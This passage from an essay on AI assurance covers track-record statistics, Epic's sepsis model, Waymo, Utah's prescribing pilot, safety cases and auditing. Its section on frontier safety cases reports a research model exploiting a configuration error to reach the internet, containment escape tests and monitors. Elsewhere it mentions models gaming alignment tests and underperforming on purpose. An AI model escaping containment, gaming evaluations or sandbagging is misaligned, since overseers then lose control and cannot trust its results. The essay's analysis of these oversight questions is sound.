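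*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption of independence and calculates the least confidence that a sceptical assessor could have in a system as failure-free tests accumulate. That confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. One possible explanation is that a very long run without failures starts to look like a streak, which an unreliable system can also have.

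A system's track record is evidence of how it will perform under similar conditions. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's updated model, Michigan would have to set the alert threshold at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia at 37. Each had tuned the model on its own patients, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Giving a system more freedom also changes its conditions, because a record earned under supervision is evidence about supervised use. Similarly, if a system behaves differently when someone is observing it, its record is evidence only about its observed behaviour.

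A mistake that nobody notices is recorded as a success. For example, a patient whose acne cream doesn't work may stop using it and tell no one. If doctors catch only half of a system's mistakes, the 95% upper bound on its error rate after *n* uses with no observed mistakes is about 6/*n* instead of 3/*n*.

Some failures are hard to recognise even when someone looks for them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a safety monitor that makes a driverless car brake. If no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or may have been unnecessary, and analysts have to work out what would have happened without it. Doctors face the same difficulty when they give antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient stays well. Salako and Muhammad also show that if a log records failures but not their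 type, an assessor who is trying to be cautious can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion, because they don't know whether the monitor missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

### When an update voids the record

The remaining assumption, that the system stays the same, causes the most trouble in practice. Suppose a hospital has used its alarm for three years and the vendor then retrains the model. The hospital has to decide whether the alarm's record from those years is still evidence of how it will perform.

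*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains that standard statistical methods need the chance of failure to stay the same, so assessors discard earlier evidence whenever the system or its use changes. By this standard, a model that its vendor updates every month never has more than a month's track record.

European law is less strict, since the AI Act requires a new assessment only after an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that this rule contains an unstated theory of what makes an AI system the same system over time. Ferrario's own theory makes it explicit that a system stays the same if it keeps its function, the set of requirements it has to meet, and the level at which it meets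 them, even if its code and data change completely. Ferrario regards retraining as part of the nature of modern AI systems, so a theory that allowed no change of parts would be useless for them.

Ferrario tests the theory on a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease changes the mix of patients, and the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. The provider also adds new fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make further changes without the provider's oversight. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that nothing important has changed. Many clinicians think they are now working with a different system, and some stop trusting it. On Ferrario's account, the system now has to meet different requirements, so the clinicians are right unless the provider had planned the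 changes in advance.

This is a sensible way to decide who needs a new certificate, but a track record carries over only if the chance of failure at the task in question does not rise. An update can therefore void the record for one task and leave it intact for another. A planned retraining can leave the alarm legally the same while changing how many cases it misses. A new explanation screen might make it a different system on Ferrario's account without changing any score.

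The same problem arises between copies of a system. The provider in Ferrario's example has sold licences to twelve healthcare institutions. If all twelve run the same system, they can pool their records and get a much tighter bound, but if each has its own tuned version, each has only its own record. Vendors have an obvious interest in claiming that their systems are identical until one fails, and then that they differ. Ferrario finds no test in the Act for when two systems in use at the same time count as the same, and for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, no other product law supplies one.

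Discarding the whole record after every update is wasteful, though, because the record sometimes still applies. Suppose engineers add a separate safety monitor to a driverless car and change nothing else, and the monitor can only take safe action. The new version can then fail only where the old version would also have failed, so it can't be worse. Similarly, an update that only adds alerts to a sepsis alarm can't make it miss more cases, although it can cause more false alarms. Retraining offers no such guarantee, because it can change every score. Littlewood and Strigini report that in some large systems with a long history of fixes, even the next fix is as likely to make the software worse as better.

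Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues show that an old version's record can guarantee only limited confidence in a new version when engineers believe, but aren't certain, that the change did no harm. If they are 90% confident that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was, then even an endless clean record for the old version guarantees only 90% confidence that the new one meets its safety target. Any further confidence has to come from using the new version.

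The words "however safe the old one was" are important because engineers may know only that new versions are usually better than old ones. In that case, good news about the old version can eventually reduce confidence in the new one. Replacing a team's best employee usually doesn't improve the team, even though replacing an average one usually does. Similarly, a longer clean record makes it more likely that the old version was the best, and so less likely that the new one is an improvement.

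Assessors can handle a change of surroundings in much the same way. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a driverless car that has driven through the winter and will now drive through the summer in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of its winter driving and 9% of its summer driving, so an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The assessor wants to know whether the car fails in fewer than one in 1,000 driving situations. After 200 summer situations without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84% confident of this, and 1,000 failure-free winter situations raise the figure to 90%. In this example, the winter situations add about as much confidence as 120 more summer ones would.

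The numbers depend on the assessor's starting beliefs, so the figure of 120 in 1,000 doesn't apply generally. The method at least requires the assessor to explain why the old evidence is relevant, whereas a vendor can advertise ten years of experience without doing so. It requires records that separate results by version and conditions, so a hospital with only yearly totals can't use it.

### Epic's sepsis model in use

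In Michigan's 2021 study, Epic's first sepsis model scored 63%, well below Epic's own range of 76% to 83%, and identified only a third of sepsis cases at the threshold the hospital used. Later studies made it unlikely that the model did worse there just because Michigan's patients were unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three outside studies covering more than 900,000 patients and got 65%, with a margin of uncertainty entirely below Epic's range.

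Results at individual hospitals varied widely around the average. In one of the three studies, which covered nine hospitals, they ranged from 54%, close to guessing, to 72%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 47% to 83% across a slightly different set of outside studies. A hospital that adopted the model because it worked well elsewhere was therefore taking a considerable risk.

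Vendors' figures aren't always too high. Patel and colleagues found that Epic's tool for predicting which patients will deteriorate scored 79% in outside studies and 80% in Epic's own. However, its tool for identifying patients near the end of life scored 76% in outside studies and 89% in Epic's own. When the results differed clearly, the vendor's were higher.

The second version of the sepsis model has done better. It scored 83% to 86% in Epic's own tests at three sites, and 82% to 92% at the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied. It also seems to give useful early warning, which critics had doubted the first version could do. When it correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted as if they suspected sepsis, depending on the site.

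Wong and colleagues say that the redesign addressed earlier concerns about method, so the poor record was useful. The record has had less effect on some customers, and more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after Michigan published its results.

### Driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless cars do crash, so the usual test of their record is whether they crash less often than people do. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, has published the best-known comparison. Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, analysed 56.7 million miles its cars drove with nobody at the wheel up to January 2025. They estimated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

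The comparison group matters as much as the distance driven. The engineer Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen argue that "safer than a human driver" is too superficial a standard, partly because a comparable group of human drivers is hard to construct. Waymo's researchers used crash rates from the areas where its taxis operate, which is much fairer than using a national average that includes rural highways. But the human drivers in those areas include people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars without modern safety features, so they are easier to beat than sober drivers in new cars. Koopman and Widen also warn that a technology can reduce total harm while shifting some of it onto different people. A fleet that protected its passengers but hit more cyclists could look good on average, so the results need to be checked separately for each group of road users.

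Deaths are much harder to measure than injuries, because human drivers in the United States cause only about one death per 100 million miles. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) cites an estimate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. This is the 3/*n* bound again, and the figure is slightly under 300 million because the actual death rate was slightly above one per 100 million miles. Waymo's study covered 56.7 million miles, about a fifth of that distance. It is strong evidence about injuries, but it could not have shown with the same confidence that Waymo's cars cause no more deaths than human drivers, even if nobody had died.

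### Turning a record into permission

Regulators can use a growing track record to decide how much a system may do without supervision. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that takes this approach with a Nolla Health AI system that prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. Supervision loosens in stages, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). The table adds the 3/*n* bound for each stage, assuming one prescription per patient and no mistakes.

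| Patients | What a doctor does | Upper bound on the mistake rate if the record stays clean |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | 3% after 100 patients |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% after 500 patients, if the doctor reviews them all |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the sample: 50 clean cases give 6% after one week and about 0.1% after a year |

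The riskiest step comes after the hundredth patient. The record is still consistent with a mistake rate of 3% then, which would mean that about 12 of the next 400 patients got a wrong prescription before a doctor had looked at it. This may well be acceptable for acne, because the system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. The same schedule would be reckless for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. A regulator who copies Utah's plan for another medicine should therefore first decide what mistake rate patients could tolerate for that medicine, then calculate the number of cases from it.

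A weekly sample of fifty cases (my table's number, not Utah's) gives little information about rare mistakes, but it could quickly reveal a sudden large rise in common ones. Combining the samples over a year gives a much tighter bound on the error rate only if the system and its patients stay much the same. If the company changes the model in June, the samples from before and after should be counted separately unless there is good reason to combine them.

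Under the AI Act, by contrast, a good record doesn't loosen the rules for a high-risk system, because its CE mark already allows sale across the EU. The provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the requirements. Separate duties to report serious incidents also apply. Monitoring can show that a system should no longer be permitted, but Utah's stages also limit how many people a bad system reaches at the beginning.

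How well monitoring works will depend on what providers measure. Ferrario notes that the Act refers to high levels of trustworthiness but includes no method for quantifying them, and recommends standard reports that make systems comparable over time and between sites. Without a standard of this kind, a provider could report accuracy one year and speed the next, which would hide a decline in either. Providers also depend on hospitals for much of the data, and staff on a busy ward have little reason to record every alert they ignore.

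AI companies have begun to describe the same idea for general-purpose systems. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it aims to give the model more autonomy as trust increases. This is harder to put into practice than Utah's plan, because Utah's system does one job and a doctor can judge each result. Claude does thousands of different jobs, so a clean record in fixing software is weak evidence of how well it would manage someone's money. Anthropic also replaces its models often, and it is unclear how much of one model's record applies to the next. More autonomy also puts a model in situations that its supervised record didn't cover. In a workable version of the plan, Anthropic would grant autonomy to particular models for particular tasks, and would state in advance what evidence is enough to grant it and what would lead the company to withdraw it.

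### Earning a record at someone's risk

Building a track record raises an ethical problem, because the people who supply the early evidence run a higher risk than those who benefit from it later. Utah's 101st patient has less protection than the first and less evidence to go on than the thousandth. The problem is most serious when the people at risk never agreed to take part, as when pedestrians share the street with a driverless taxi that only its passengers chose to use.

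Waiting also does harm, because patients die of sepsis that a good alarm would have caught and human drivers kill people every day. That is a reason to let useful systems build a track record, but not to expose people to risks that better planning would avoid. A hospital can run a new alarm silently and compare its scores with what happened to the patients. A doctor can check each prescription first, as in Utah, so that the system's mistakes go on its record without reaching patients. These methods can't entirely replace real use. A silent trial can measure how well an alarm predicts sepsis, for example, but not whether nurses will respond to it on a night shift.

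Evidence from before release can also reduce how much evidence has to come from use. Suppose a hospital judges that a prescribing system's earlier tests count as much as 900 clean uses. After 100 clean prescriptions on real patients, the chance that the next 100 are also clean is 1,001/1,101, or 91%. Someone who knew only about the 100 prescriptions would put it at 50%. The figure of 900 is hard to justify, since a test on stored records rarely provides as much evidence as a real case.

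Bishop and colleagues start instead from the probability that a system has no dangerous design faults, based on evidence such as how carefully its developers built and checked it. They then assume the worst about everything else. If that probability is 82%, a record without mishaps gives 95% confidence that the system will get through another period of the same length without one. If it is about 90%, the same record gives nearly as much confidence for a period five times as long.

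Bishop and colleagues' method offers a way to decide how fast a fleet of vehicles may grow. California has separate permits for testing driverless cars with a human driver on board, testing them without one, and offering them to the public. A regulator could allow each stage to last only as long as the record supports. With a fixed number of vehicles and a fivefold extension, two clean months would justify another ten. But if a factory keeps adding vehicles at a steady rate, the fleet uses up its allowance faster, and a clean year justifies only about another year and a half. If the company then opens a second factory, the period becomes shorter still.

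The method suits a truck in a closed mine better than a car in a city. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that a car for ordinary roads is free of dangerous faults. Their worked example for such cars is an approximation that holds only while a small test fleet is starting out. They also discuss extending the method to cases where people are fairly confident only that the failure rate is very low. The method also assumes that the design causes no mishaps. After one, the probability that the system has no dangerous faults is zero, and the regulator has to redo the calculation on a different basis.

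Predicting safety far beyond the length of a track record also depends almost entirely on what people knew beforehand. To be 95% confident that a system will run without a mishap for 100 times as long as it already has, an assessor must have been about 95% confident, before it carried any passengers, that it had no dangerous faults.

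## Assurance: turning evidence into grounds for trust

A hospital that wants to be confident in an AI alarm before switching it on has to rely mostly on other people's assessments, because it didn't build the alarm and may have nobody who can test it. The CDEI's 2021 roadmap divides assurance into two problems. The information problem is finding out, reliably and consistently, whether a system deserves trust. The communication problem is explaining the answer to people who can't check it themselves, in a form that lets them adjust their trust accordingly.

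Producing good evidence about an AI system doesn't ensure that organisations will act on it. The Michigan researchers found in 2021 that Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly, but more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it four years later. A CE mark has the opposite weakness, since anyone can recognise it but it conveys very little information about the product.

### Five elements from accounting

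The CDEI borrowed its model of assurance from accountants, who define an assurance engagement by five elements: a three-party relationship, a subject matter, criteria, evidence and a conclusion. Somebody has to settle most of these before testing starts.

Assurance involves three parties: the one responsible for what is examined, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who relies on the result. For a sepsis alarm, these could be the vendor, an assurance firm and the hospital. But if the hospital tunes the alarm on its own patients and sets its own threshold, it becomes partly responsible for how the alarm behaves, and the users are then its doctors and patients. They won't learn much from the assurance firm's report on the vendor's standard product.

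The subject matter has to be something a practitioner can identify and measure consistently. "The alarm" is too vague, but "the alerts that version 2 produced on this hospital's adult general wards between January and June, at a fixed threshold" would be specific enough.

Criteria are the benchmarks for judging the subject matter. The hospital's criteria might be that the alarm catches at least 60% of sepsis cases before a clinician acts and that at least one alert in five is right. A financial auditor can take most criteria from established accounting rules, but the technical standards for AI are unfinished, so the assurer or the customer often has to write the criteria.

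Evidence has to be sufficient, meaning that there is enough of it, and appropriate, meaning that it is relevant and reliable. Suppose the alarm catches 130 of 200 sepsis cases in a silent trial. That is 65%, which seems to meet the 60% criterion. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

which comes to about 7 percentage points here. The true figure could therefore be as low as 58%. The same result from 800 cases would have a margin of about 3 points and would clear the benchmark. No number of cases from a children's hospital would be appropriate evidence about adults.

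In the conclusion, the practitioner tells the user how much assurance they obtained. Accountants distinguish reasonable assurance, in which they state that the subject matter meets the criteria, from limited assurance, in which they state only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. After a trial of 200 cases, an honest practitioner would write that the alarm caught 65% of them but that the trial was too small to show that the alarm meets the criterion, a qualification that a pass mark can't express.

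One weakness in the comparison with accounting is that a company's accounts describe a past year, whereas a hospital reads a report on an alarm to learn how well the alarm will work next year, possibly after an update. An AI assurer therefore has to say how long the conclusion should hold and which changes would invalidate it.

### What each technique can support

The CDEI places assurance techniques on a spectrum from impact assessment to formal verification. Impact assessments deal with possible harms that are uncertain and not yet observable. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has some property, and works only for properties with an exact definition. For each technique, the table gives an example claim about the sepsis alarm that it could support.

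| Technique | What the assurer does | A claim it could support |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Judges in advance whom the system might harm, and how | The hospital has a plan for patients whom the alarm misses |
| Compliance audit | Compares an organisation's conduct with laws or its own policies | The vendor followed its procedure for testing updates |
| Bias audit | Looks for unfair differences in a system's data or results | The alarm caught similar shares of cases among men and women |
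| Performance testing | Measures a system against figures set beforehand | The alarm caught at least 60% of cases on these wards |
| Certification | Attests, as an independent body, that something met a standard | The alarm met a named standard on a given date |
| Formal verification | Proves a property mathematically | Every score above the threshold triggers an alert |

Canada's impact assessment for federal agencies has 48 questions about risk and 33 about reducing it, and the resulting score determines which of four levels of rules applies. An assurer can confirm that an agency answered the questions and took the measures it promised, but whether it considered the right harms is a matter of judgement.

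A formal proof gives much more certainty, but only about properties that can be defined exactly. It could show that every score above the threshold triggers an alert, but not that the alarm finds sepsis, because researchers disagree about when a patient has sepsis. The CDEI also says that nobody can formally guarantee that an AI system's outputs are fair, which is slightly too strong, because an engineer might be able to prove that changing a patient's recorded sex never changes the score. But the engineer couldn't prove that this amounts to fairness, and it might not if the illness tended to look different in men and women.

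Vendors can mislead buyers by using one assurance technique to support a claim that needs another. For example, a vendor might cite a completed impact assessment to show that a medical alarm is accurate, or a proof about the alarm's software to show that it helps patients, though neither is evidence for the claim.

British companies know some of these techniques much better than others. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which absorbed the CDEI, commissioned a survey of 1,347 business leaders for its report *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). Of those surveyed, 98% were familiar with risk assessment and 94% with performance testing, but 62% with bias audits and 35% with red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI complied with existing British rules, so many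 may struggle to use techniques they have heard of.

### Certifying an organisation or a system

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation manages its work on AI. Like the European standard EN 18286, it applies to the organisation. A certificate is evidence that a vendor assesses risks, gives named people responsibility for them and reviews its own work. It does not show what share of sepsis cases the vendor's alarm catches.

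Certifying how a system behaves requires testing that system. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a service sold by the British Standards Institution that comes closer to this. The institution's staff examine a system's algorithms, models and datasets to check that it performs as intended, and use a separate technical standard to measure bias. Checking performance against intentions still requires care, because what a vendor intends can differ from what a hospital needs, as it did with Epic's first model.

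Management certificates have one advantage over test results, which apply to only one version of the alarm and can become invalid after retraining. A certificate for the vendor's procedures covers every version the vendor makes. If those procedures are good, they should also catch some faults that an outside tester would miss. But the certificate covers so many products because it certifies nothing specific about any of them.

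OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 that emerging standards, including ISO 42001, inform its approach to risk. This is weaker than claiming to be certified, because a company can take ideas from a standard without following all of it or letting anyone check.

A certificate is also only as reliable as the body that issued it. In Britain, the national accreditation service, UKAS, checks these bodies and accredits them. In 2025, it was running a pilot to accredit organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. A hospital that relies on one of these certificates trusts the certifier to have judged the vendor well and UKAS to have judged the certifier well, even though nobody in this chain may have seen the alarm work.

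### A small safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. Unlike a checklist, a safety case requires its writer to explain why the evidence supports the claim about the system.

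Here is an invented case for the sepsis alarm. Its scope is version 2 of the alarm, on one hospital's adult general wards, as a prompt for a nurse to examine a patient. Its objective is the top claim that at least as many patients with sepsis will get treatment in time as before. Four sub-claims support it:

1. The alarm flags 60% of sepsis cases early enough to matter. The evidence is a silent trial that included 800 cases.
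2. Nurses examine flagged patients within half an hour. The evidence is a month of ward logs from a live trial.
3. Nurses keep examining the other patients as often as before. The evidence is that they all attended a training course.
4. The hospital would notice if the alarm got worse, and would switch it off. The evidence is a monthly check and a named manager with the power to act.

The first two sub-claims are meant to show that some patients get treatment sooner, the third that nobody gets it later, and the fourth that patients are protected if the alarm changes.

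The third sub-claim is the weak point. Suppose that nurses' routine examinations alone catch 70 of every 100 cases in time. If the examinations continue and the alarm catches 60% of the 30 cases they miss, the ward catches 88. But nurses may come to treat the alarm's silence as an all-clear and stop the examinations. The ward then catches only the 60 cases that the alarm flags, ten fewer than before the hospital bought it, even though the alarm performs exactly as it did in the trial.

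Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater, because the top claim fails if the doubt proves correct. Attendance at a course can't rule it out, so the hospital would have to count how often nurses examined unflagged patients before and after the alarm was introduced. If the number fell sharply, the case would still fail even with a better trial of the alarm's accuracy.

### Safety cases for frontier models

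OpenAI is working towards safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It concedes that these cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability adds its own complexity.

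This moves the safety case to an earlier stage, since Feakins and colleagues' definition concerns deployment. The reason is that a model could do harm before anyone has considered releasing it. In a recent case, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards from training to release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that a model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees can use the model and another before the public can. OpenAI says that asking for stronger evidence slows its releases, and that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra and other models that needed more time to meet its standards.

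The safeguards can form a small safety case, whose top claim would be that a research model can't do serious damage outside its test environment. One sub-claim is that the environment contains the model, which OpenAI tests by having teams of its models try to escape. Another is that monitors would notice an escape, and a third is that staff could stop the model in time. The configuration error defeated the first sub-claim in September, though the monitors did detect the model. OpenAI doesn't claim that its environments are impossible to breach, so the case depends heavily on stopping a model quickly. OpenAI's control system can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of receiving an instruction. Noticing the problem takes additional time, and whether the total is short enough depends on what the model can do in the meantime, which is likely to grow.

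### Looking for support and missing refutation

An old criticism of safety cases is that their writers look for evidence that the system is safe and overlook evidence that it isn't. The writers usually work for the organisation that wants approval, and they know from the top claim what they are supposed to find. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the hazard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people involved in the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for decades. He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases".

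A new name would help only a little. It would help more to make writers list the strongest doubts about each sub-claim and state in advance what result would defeat it, and to have a separate team try to prove the case wrong. OpenAI's escape tests partly do this for containment. A failed escape attempt is better evidence than a description of the barriers, but only if the models were capable of finding a way out and really tried.

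Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, thinks that checking companies' claims is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that what companies say about the risk of losing control of AI is too imprecise to verify or disprove. For example, a model may score well on a test of alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because its training taught it to game such tests. Cotra wants outside investigators to form hypotheses about the risks, look for ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that outsiders could judge the investigators as well as the companies.

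Independent review is a good remedy for one-sided evidence, since a reader with no stake in the result is more likely to notice what is missing. But it has practical limits. For example, METR's report on a July security incident involving OpenAI's models and the AI company Hugging Face explained its methods but left out the prompts and code behind its analysis.

Others object to making a company's permission to proceed depend on a safety case. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable of being dangerous. Reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under great pressure to let development continue. Companies could then carry on as dangerously as before, but with "a stamp of approval". Westover would rather restrict AI development directly,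 for instance by banning the use of models less than six months old for AI research.

If Westover is right that no compelling case exists, a strict reviewer would reject every case, and the procedure itself would halt development. The objection therefore depends on reviewers being lenient. That fear is reasonable, but it is an argument against accepting a weak case as permission, not against requiring companies to write a case. A company that has to write down its argument may discover that it has no evidence for one of the steps. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require some of this work. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, along with limits on the speed of development.

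### Britain's assurance industry

The British government hopes that a market of assurance firms will supply much of the evidence that buyers of AI need. DSIT counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in the UK in 2024. They employed about 12,600 people and generated about £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the cost of the goods and services used to produce it. Only 84 specialised in assurance. The largest group, 225 firms, were AI developers, so their independence as assurers is an obvious concern. Another 182 were diversified firms, and 33 were companies that had adopted AI and assured it in-house.

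The government has published two forecasts for the size of the UK's AI assurance market in 2035. DSIT's 2024 report forecasts £6.53 billion if the market keeps growing at about its recent rate, which works out at roughly 18% a year. The 2025 roadmap forecasts more than £18.8 billion if Britain removes the barriers to widespread use of AI. Reaching that figure would take growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. The larger forecast therefore depends mostly on how much AI people will use.

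The roadmap names four obstacles:

- Quality. Buyers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. Certificates of competence exist, but no organisation with UKAS accreditation issues any of them.
- Skills. Assurers need to understand machine learning, law, standards and the sector they work in, and there is no clear route into the job. Firms mostly train auditors themselves.
- Information. AI companies may be unwilling to give assurers the access they need.
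- Innovation. Assurance methods have to keep up with AI, but the market gives firms little incentive to invest in new ones. The government promised a fund of £11 million for this.

To illustrate the problem of quality, the roadmap warns that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could result in harm. DSIT's earlier account of this World Privacy Forum finding said that 38% of the tools the Forum assessed mentioned, recommended or incorporated such measures. A tool can mention a measure without using it, so the figure is weaker evidence than the roadmap suggests.

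The government considered three ways to raise quality. It could certify the processes that assurers use, such as a method of bias testing, accredit assurance firms, or develop a profession with qualifications for individuals. It chose the profession because it judged the market too immature for the other two. It decided not to certify processes yet partly because a certificate might imply a consensus about methods that doesn't exist. Certifying AI products was outside the roadmap's scope, so even if the plan succeeds, it won't show a hospital which sepsis alarm to buy, though it may help the hospital find someone competent to advise it.

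In June 2026, the government launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, led by BCS, the professional body for IT, to start building the profession. BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* lists the consortium's first-year tasks: a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and guidance on what information assurers need from their customers. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, published after the launch, still describes the code and the framework as work to be done. So far, the consortium has mainly organised itself and divided up the work. The trade association techUK, for example, runs the consortium's Industry Advisory Group and aims to represent the companies that build, buy and deploy AI, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

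### Promoting an industry and vouching for it

The consortium also has the task of "building the credibility and status" of assurance services. Assurers can gain credibility by doing more rigorous work or by marketing themselves better. People may therefore trust assurers more than they should, which is the same problem that arose with trust in AI.

Promoting the assurance market also encourages rigour when customers want the truth. A hospital choosing an alarm will pay for an assurer who finds the faults, and if more hospitals do so, good assurers will prosper. But DSIT found that most customers currently seek assurance to protect their reputations. A vendor with that aim gets little from an assurer who often reports bad news. The market could grow quickly by serving such vendors, so its revenue would not show whether assurers were rigorous.

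Promoting the assurance market may already affect how officials present the evidence. In the foreword to DSIT's 2024 report, the minister wrote that the market could pass £6.53 billion "if action is taken". The report says that the market could reach that figure even if many of the current barriers remain. The foreword slightly exaggerates what government policy would achieve, and assurers are supposed to catch this kind of overstatement.

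The government also has good reasons to promote the industry. Hospitals commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them, and most won't start testing unless they can hire somebody to do it. The roadmap does more than promote existing services, since it acknowledges that their quality is unclear. Promoting the industry and policing assurers don't have to conflict if different bodies do them. A trade association can recruit customers while a separate body, with no growth target, investigates complaints and expels assurers who break the code. This is difficult under a voluntary code, because a lenient assurer can decline to sign it.

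The government could also judge assurers by publishing how often each one refuses approval and how often the systems it approves later fail. These records would take time to become informative. If an assurer had approved 50 systems and none had failed, the true failure rate among systems it approves could still be about 6%, and that assumes vendors report their failures.

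## Auditing: who checks, with what access, and who pays

A good record of past approvals can't show a hospital whether an assurer did its latest job properly. The hospital also needs to know who did the checking, what the vendor let them see and who paid them.

These questions matter because people who rely on an audit or any other check are trusting whoever did the checking instead of the system. That helps a doctor only if the doctor has better reason to trust the auditor than to trust the vendor.

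An auditor needs competence, independence, access, and a duty to report to people outside the vendor, and strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. When auditing a hospital's sepsis alarm, an auditor who never asks how the vendor dated the onset of sepsis won't notice that the alarm mostly goes off after doctors have acted. One who hopes for next year's contract may notice the problem and play it down. Even an expert with no stake in the result can't find a fault in files that the vendor keeps closed. And if the auditor tells only the vendor about a fault, the hospital can't act on it.

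### Who audits, and what they can see

Internal auditors work for the company whose system they check. They can see almost everything, but they report to its managers. Contracted auditors come from outside and see what their contract allows. Fully outside auditors, such as academics, journalists and customers, have no agreement with the company and can publish what they like, but they usually see only what the product does.

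The table shows what each level of access adds.

| Access | What an auditor can find | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only: the auditor gives the system inputs and studies its outputs | Wrong or harmful outputs, unequal results for different groups, and dangerous abilities that ordinary tests bring out | Abilities that take unusual skill to bring out, and systems the company hasn't disclosed |
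| The model's internals | Signs that a model is underperforming on purpose, and what it could do if someone retrained it | Whether staff followed the company's own rules |
| Company records and staff | Skipped safety checks, selective reporting of test results, and past incidents | Anything that nobody wrote down or that somebody falsified |

An outsider can find much the same faults by querying a system as the company's own staff can, and is freer to publish them. The Michigan researchers exposed the weakness of Epic's first sepsis model by comparing its scores with what happened to patients. It is harder for outsiders to get a model's internals and the developer's records, unless the developer has published the model or a court or regulator forces it to open its files. An internal auditor with those files could discover that a vendor tried five alert thresholds and reported only the best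 result, but would be reporting this to the managers who approved it.

Contracted audits are supposed to give independent assessors an insider's access, but in practice companies have a lot of control over these audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of the most capable models usually negotiate a separate contract for each assessment and can influence its timing, its scope and what the assessor publishes. Assessors also know that they could lose access to the next model if their report is harsh. Even so, outside testing by British and American government institutes has found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them.

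An auditor given more access to one system may still miss the main risk. The auditor may correctly conclude that a company's public chatbot is well controlled while employees use a more powerful version with fewer safeguards. The company may also change the chatbot's filters or give it new tools a week after the audit, or thieves may copy the underlying model from a poorly protected server and run it with no filters at all. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

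Companies have some good reasons to limit access. Their files contain trade secrets, and people could misuse instructions for attacking a model. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees the questions can train its model to answer them. One solution is a secure computing environment where auditors can test a model but not copy it, and the company can't see the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software for this, but only on small systems that were not in use.

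### An experiment with pollution auditors

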